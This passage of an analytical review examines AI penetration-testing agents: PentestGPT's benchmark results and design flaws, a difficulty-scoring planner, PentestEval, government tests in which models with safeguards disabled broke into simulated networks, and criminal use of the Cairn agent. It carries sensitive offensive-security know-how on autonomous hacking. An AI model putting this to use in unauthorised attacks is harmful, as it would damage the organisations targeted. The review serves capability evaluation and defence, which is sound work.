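They also tested an alternative in which the model chooses tasks from a fixed tree, based on a public catalogue of attackers' methods, instead of writing its own. With GPT-4, the fixed tree did only slightly better than PentestGPT, completing 78.6% of the sub-tasks, but PentestGPT needed about three times as many queries. With weaker models, the fixed tree did far better, completing 71.8% of the sub-tasks with Llama-3-8B and 72.8% with Gemini 1.5, against 13.5% and 16.5% for PentestGPT. A model apparently has to be quite capable before it can maintain its own plan, which would also explain why PentestGPT helped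 GPT-3.5 so little.

Isozaki and colleagues got much worse results. They tested PentestGPT on 13 VulnHub machines with 152 tasks, and their figures imply that it completed 34% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model took over any machine without failing at least one step. The results were this poor even though the researchers supplied the correct step after each failure and let the model continue.

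The machines and models differed from the original ones, but stricter limits on human help may also have mattered. Isozaki and colleagues complain that the original study didn't clearly define how much the human could do. They point to a video of Deng using PentestGPT on another machine, where he works out himself that a firewall is causing a problem, selects the useful part of a tool's output, and writes and runs a script without asking the model. The video suggests that an expert would get more out of PentestGPT than a beginner, though it shows a demonstration rather than a controlled test, and the benchmark testers had instructions not to help in this way.

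Deng (2024) is inconsistent about how much expertise PentestGPT requires. In *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix*, the guide for reviewers of the software, he writes that people with no expert knowledge can use it to perform a penetration test, but also that proficiency in penetration testing is essential to use it effectively. Two certified testers using PentestGPT completed Hackable II, an easy machine, in only 6 of 10 tests. Deng also warns that exact replication is difficult, partly because ChatGPT no longer offered the version of GPT-4 used in the study.

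### Live machines and a past competition

Deng and colleagues also tried PentestGPT on ten "active" HackTheBox machines, meaning ones in the site's current competition. Five were easy and five were medium difficulty. PentestGPT had five tries at each, and the researchers counted a machine as solved if at least one try succeeded.

The paper is inconsistent about how many machines PentestGPT solved in this experiment. The introduction gives four, while the results table gives a total of six but lists successes on only five. Five is almost certainly correct, because the text describing the results also gives four easy machines and one medium. PentestGPT succeeded in 17 of 50 runs overall.

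PentestGPT mostly solved machines that human players had found manageable. These included the four with the most completions by other users. The only medium-difficulty machine it solved had almost twice as many completions as any other medium machine.

OpenAI's charges came to $131.50. The paper reports an average of $21.90 per target, which is this total divided by six, but five machines were solved, so the average should be $26.30. Neither average includes the time of the person carrying out the instructions, which would probably cost a company far more.

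The other trial used picoMini, a CTF competition with 21 challenges. PentestGPT again had five tries at each challenge. It solved nine, two of them in only one of the five tries. According to the introduction, it scored 1,500 out of a possible 4,200 points, but the scores listed for the individual challenges add up to 1,400 out of 5,600.

Deng and colleagues say this placed PentestGPT 24th among 248 teams. But picoMini took place in 2021, before GPT-4 was available, so the ranking compares an attempt made after the competition with scores from the original event. It gives a rough idea of the difficulty of the challenges PentestGPT could solve.

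### Whether the models had seen the solutions

People publish detailed solutions to practice machines, and a model trained on these solutions could repeat them without working anything out. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this could invalidate their results. As safeguards, they asked the models whether they were familiar with each machine, and they state that the benchmark consists of machines launched after 2021, too late to be in OpenAI's training data.

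The claim about dates is wrong for at least two of the benchmark machines. *Falafel Writeup*, an undated online solution, gives February 2018 as the release date of Falafel, one of the hard machines. nepcodex's *Hackable II Walkthrough* (2021) shows that a solution to Hackable II was public by June 2021. Carrier, the machine in the worked example, is also too old. It came out in September 2018 and retired in March 2019, according to 0xdf's *HTB* (2019). The preprint's earlier, weaker claim that the benchmark included machines from after 2021 may well be true.

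Asking the models is also a weak safeguard, because a model can reproduce text without being able to report that the text was in its training data.

Later research suggests that the problem can be serious. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues that found 71 cases of memorisation on a fixed benchmark. When they removed those cases, the agent's average success rate fell by 29%. Some newer projects take more precautions. CHECKMATE excludes HackTheBox machines because so many solutions are public, according to the review *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026). *PentestEval* (2025), another benchmark, compares the date each flaw became public with each model's training cutoff.

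Memorisation probably distorts PentestGPT's absolute scores more than its advantage over GPT-4, because both systems used the same model and could draw on the same remembered solutions. It could still inflate that advantage, since breaking a test into small, clearly labelled tasks might help the model recall the next step of a solution.

Deng and colleagues best address the concern that PentestGPT had memorised solutions with their experiment on active HackTheBox machines. These were recent, and players normally don't publish solutions until a machine retires. PentestGPT solved four of the five easy machines, close to its six out of seven on the benchmark, so it can't have relied entirely on memory. It solved one of the five medium machines, compared with two of four on the benchmark, but with so few machines that difference could easily be chance.

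## From assistant to autonomous agent

Unlike the 2024 tool, PentestGPT 1.0 doesn't need a person to run its commands. It drives Claude Code or Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

According to the PentestGPT README, the agent works through fixed stages, passing its findings from one stage to the next. On a CTF challenge, it surveys the target, breaks in and writes up how it did so. On a penetration test, it lists the client's systems, identifies their vulnerabilities and writes a report. The older design, with its three modules and task tree, remains available as a "legacy" mode in which a person directs every step. This mode works with models from more companies and with those running on the user's own computer.

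Fixed stages are a much simpler plan than the task tree, and within each stage Claude Code or Codex decides what to do. It isn't obvious that the stages help. PentestGPT's developers added a comparison with a single agent working without stages, according to the log of code changes in *Automated Penetration Testing Agentic Framework Powered by Large Language Models*. The autonomous version they now maintain has a different design, in which a supervisor chooses one task at a time and an executor carries it out. They support it only in an isolated environment where every target is authorised.

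In December 2025 PentestGPT solved 90 of the 104 web security challenges (86.5%) in a suite from the security company XBOW. The developers have changed the software since then, and they sensibly call this "a historical research result" that doesn't guarantee how the current agent will perform. They don't name the model it used, though the choice of model matters a great deal for this kind of agent.

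### Failures of tools and failures of planning

In a February 2026 paper, *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng and colleagues tried to explain why such agents fail. They describe the work as an analysis of 28 systems, but only ten met their criteria. The others included commercial products with no published details and tools that detected vulnerabilities without exploiting them.

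The team tested five systems: the 2024 PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise. Each attempted the XBOW suite, the 13 machines from the original PentestGPT study, and GOAD, a practice network of five Windows computers set up like a company's. The XBOW challenges usually take one to three steps. An attack on GOAD takes five to ten steps and often depends on using a password from one computer to get into another.

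Newer models raised the scores and narrowed the differences between systems. On XBOW, the five systems solved 27–39% of the challenges with GPT-4o and 40–49% with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues conclude that many earlier designs, including the method their own PentestGPT used to condense long text, compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

The evidence for this convergence is weaker on the 13 machines. The team reports that the gap between the best and worst systems shrank from two machines to one, but this leaves out Cochise, which stayed at four machines while the others reached seven or eight. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two to four. Excluding it could be justified because it specialises in company networks, but the team doesn't mention the exclusion when giving the figures.

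Two researchers then read the logs of 200 failed attempts, 40 from each system, and sorted the failures into two types. In Type A failures, 42% of the total, the agent chose the right approach but lacked a tool or used one incorrectly. In Type B failures, the other 58%, the agent had adequate tools but managed the work badly. It lost track of a password it had found, pursued one lead for too long, kept gathering information without acting on it, or completed individual steps without connecting them.

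Type A failures were more common on short tasks, making up 68% of failures on XBOW, while Type B made up 79% on GOAD. Better tools help with Type A. When the researchers gave the 2024 PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. Deng and colleagues also state in their introduction that adding a difficulty estimate cut the Type B failure rate from 58% to 27%, but this result is harder to assess because they never describe the experiment.

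They argue the problem is that agents can't judge how hard a task is while working on it. An agent that can't tell whether a lead needs three more steps or 30 has no good basis for deciding when to give up.

### How the new agent estimates difficulty

The team built an agent called PentestGPT v2 to test this idea. Its code repository is named Excalibur. The paper uses "PentestGPT v1.0" for the 2024 tool, not the autonomous version 1.0 described above.

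PentestGPT v2 keeps a tree of possible lines of attack and scores the difficulty of each from four quantities between 0 and 1:

- *H* is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled so that the shortest current lead scores 0 and the longest scores 1.
- *E* is the strength of the evidence, averaged over the steps that led to this point. A guess scores 0.3, a confirmed vulnerability 0.8 and a successful login 1.
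- *C* is the share of the model's context window already in use.
- *S* is the success rate of earlier attempts on the same lead.

The difficulty score is a weighted sum:

*Difficulty* = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

If the score is below 0.3, the agent tries to exploit the lead. If it is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information first. Between 0.3 and 0.6, the model chooses which to do. The agent abandons a lead that scores above 0.8 after three attempts, but can return to it after finding a relevant password. The agent also uses the score to pick its next lead, along with how promising each lead looks and how little it has explored that lead.

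Suppose the agent is testing the library catalogue from the earlier example and has two leads. One is a hunch about a staff page, which has weak evidence (0.3), looks like the longer route and has failed four times. The other is a confirmed flaw in an old server program (0.8), which looks like the shorter route and is untried. The context window is half full. The agent smooths its success rates so that a few attempts don't count for too much. With the usual formula, four failures give a rate of one in six, and an untried lead starts at one in two.

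The staff page then scores 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.78, and the server flaw scores 0 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.26. The agent would therefore pursue the server flaw. If it returned to the staff page, it would look for more information before trying again.

The formula can also make the agent abandon a lead because its context window has filled up, even if nothing about the lead has changed. If the window were 70% full, the staff page would score 0.82 and the agent would abandon it. After four failures, even the weakest possible lead scores above 0.8 only if the window is more than about 62% full, whereas the team considers 40% the ideal limit. Yet PentestGPT v2 abandoned an average of 4.2 leads per machine, so either its context window was often fuller than the ideal or the software doesn't follow the published formula exactly.

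Using relative estimates of the remaining steps is better justified. In a pilot with 50 logs, the model's estimates were wrong by 4.2 steps on average, but it ranked tasks from shorter to longer fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect). The exact weights matter little. On the 30 runs the team used for tuning, the agent completed 73.8% of sub-tasks with the chosen weights and 71.2% with equal weights.

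The other two main parts of PentestGPT v2 are a tool layer and a memory system. The tool layer gives the model a standard way to use 38 security tools and look up documentation, which addresses Type A failures. The memory system stores hosts, passwords and other findings in a database outside the conversation, so the agent can retrieve them after the original text has left its context window.

### What the added parts contributed

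PentestGPT v2 solved 91% of the XBOW challenges in the best of three runs with Claude Opus 4.5, and 89% on average. The best earlier system solved 61%. PentestGPT v2 also gained control of 12 of the 13 machines, compared with nine for the best earlier systems, and four of the five GOAD hosts, compared with two.

Deng and colleagues started with a bare agent and added one part at a time to find out where the gains came from. All results in the table use GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The first row gives the best earlier result on each benchmark.

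| Configuration | XBOW challenges | Machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 61% | 9 | 2 |
| Bare agent with a command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Tool layer added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Planner added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Memory added (full PentestGPT v2) | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The bare agent did about as well as the specialised systems, which supports the claim that their designs had become much less useful. The gains also fit the two failure types. Tools helped most on the short XBOW challenges and not at all on GOAD, where the planner and the memory each added one host.

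But one host is a small gain on a single five-host network, even though the full system took over the same four hosts in all three trials. The planner row also combines two changes, the tree search and the difficulty estimate, so it can't support the team's conclusion that the difficulty estimate adds something beyond the tree. The closest evidence comes from the tuning runs, where the agent completed 73.8% of sub-tasks when it considered difficulty in choosing its next lead and 68.4% when it didn't.

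The PentestGPT v2 paper omits the most useful comparison, which is with PentestGPT 1.0. Version 1.0 solved 90 XBOW challenges with only fixed stages and an off-the-shelf coding agent, while v2 solved 95 in its best run. The models may have differed, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that short challenges don't need an elaborate planner. The paper also leaves Claude Code and Codex out of its baselines, so its results don't show how much the planner would add to a good general-purpose agent on longer tasks.

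In the logs from the 13 machines, PentestGPT v2 followed a lead for an average of 5.1 steps before switching, compared with 12.4 for the 2024 tool. On Falafel, the 2024 tool stalled after 47 failed attempts to crack a password, while PentestGPT v2 gave up on cracking and found another way past the login.

PentestGPT v2 failed on PlayerTwo, the only machine it didn't solve, because of the same readiness to give up. It found the service it needed to exploit, which used a custom protocol with no public documentation, but abandoned the lead after three failures. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't show whether a task is hopeless or just unfamiliar.

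The team also entered PentestGPT v2 in a HackTheBox season from May to August 2025. It solved 10 of 13 newly released machines, which had no published solutions, and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. The team says that solving all eight easy and medium machines suggests the system is ready for "typical enterprise targets". That goes too far because, as the team notes elsewhere in the paper, real companies may have active defences.

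### Whether better models are enough

Deng and colleagues argue that larger models alone won't eliminate the planning problem. Their best evidence is that the earlier systems never took over more than two GOAD hosts, whichever model they used. But those systems were mostly built around the limitations of older models, and the newest models in the study date from 2025.

*PentestEval*, a benchmark that Deng co-wrote, first appeared in December 2025 and covers 346 tasks in 12 simulated web systems. To show more closely where models fail, it splits a penetration test into stages and scores each one separately against experts' answers. Nine models averaged only 0.25 for choosing what to attack next, where 1 means full agreement with the experts. Sorting the weaknesses by a standard severity rating, without any AI, scored 0.245.

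The researchers then measured how much these mistakes mattered. A simple pipeline using GPT-4o completed 31% of its attacks. Giving it the experts' list of weaknesses raised its success rate to 50%, and removing the weaknesses that didn't apply raised it to 53%. Adding the experts' choices of what to attack next raised it to 67%. Planning was therefore a bottleneck, but finding the weaknesses was a bigger one. Even with all this help, the pipeline failed a third of the time because it also had to write working attack code.

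*PentestEval* also gives some evidence that better reasoning can improve planning without a separate planner. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, the score for choosing what to attack rose from 0.32 to 0.55 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.28 to 0.48 for Claude 3.7. GPT-4o and several others didn't improve. All nine models are now old, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

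In July 2026 Deng and eight co-authors published *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, which covers 81 papers. They still list multi-stage attacks as one of three main open problems, along with unreliable evaluation and scarce training data. They also describe a newer approach, in which developers train models by trial and error on tasks that a program can grade, such as CTF challenges. If this works, the model learns to plan and needs less planning software around it.

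The strongest evidence that better models can overcome the problem comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

On 1 December, AISI announced results on a much harder network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

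The test conditions favoured the models. The test had no active defenders to notice an intrusion and respond, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with cyberattacks. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary user could do with the public versions, or whether a company's security team would have stopped the attack.

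AISI compared models, not ways of organising an agent, so its results don't show that planning software is useless. A planner might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol succeed, or made the newer models faster or cheaper. The results also don't show how much of the improvement came from better planning and how much from other skills, such as finding flaws.

Even so, a change from no successes to complete success between models is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Deng's claim. His team found that planning failures dominate in long attacks, and here newer models overcame whatever had stopped the older one. The models also found routes that nobody had planted, although Deng and colleagues had argued in February that current LLMs could not carry out exploitation requiring creative reasoning. They had acknowledged that future models might solve problems they classed as hard, and this seems to have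 happened within ten months.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, similarly found that the average success rate on complete attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. These scenarios test planning and recovery from setbacks as well as technical skill. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges in a separate set on real software and hardware.

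### Criminal use of AI penetration-testing tools

Attackers already use autonomous agents of this kind. Cairn, an open-source AI penetration-testing tool that is not Deng's work, is one example. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, reported in October that at least three groups had used it to steal money and gain lasting access to victims' systems.

The attackers could be found because they left their control panels open to the internet. Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, counted more than 20 exposed panels that were probably malicious. Attackers who secured their panels would not appear in that count, so the true number could be higher. The investigation also found many panels that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers. The dispute over publishing attack tools is hard to resolve because both groups use them.

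Amazon investigated another Cairn operation, against universities in East Asia, in which the agents needed little direction. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the operator supplied targets and a goal, and the agents chose each step themselves. They may have found a previously unknown flaw, but they also spent 16 hours and 148 actions on one failed attempt. Deng's team would probably attribute that to poor judgement about when to give up, though wasted effort matters less to an attacker who doesn't have to supervise the agents.
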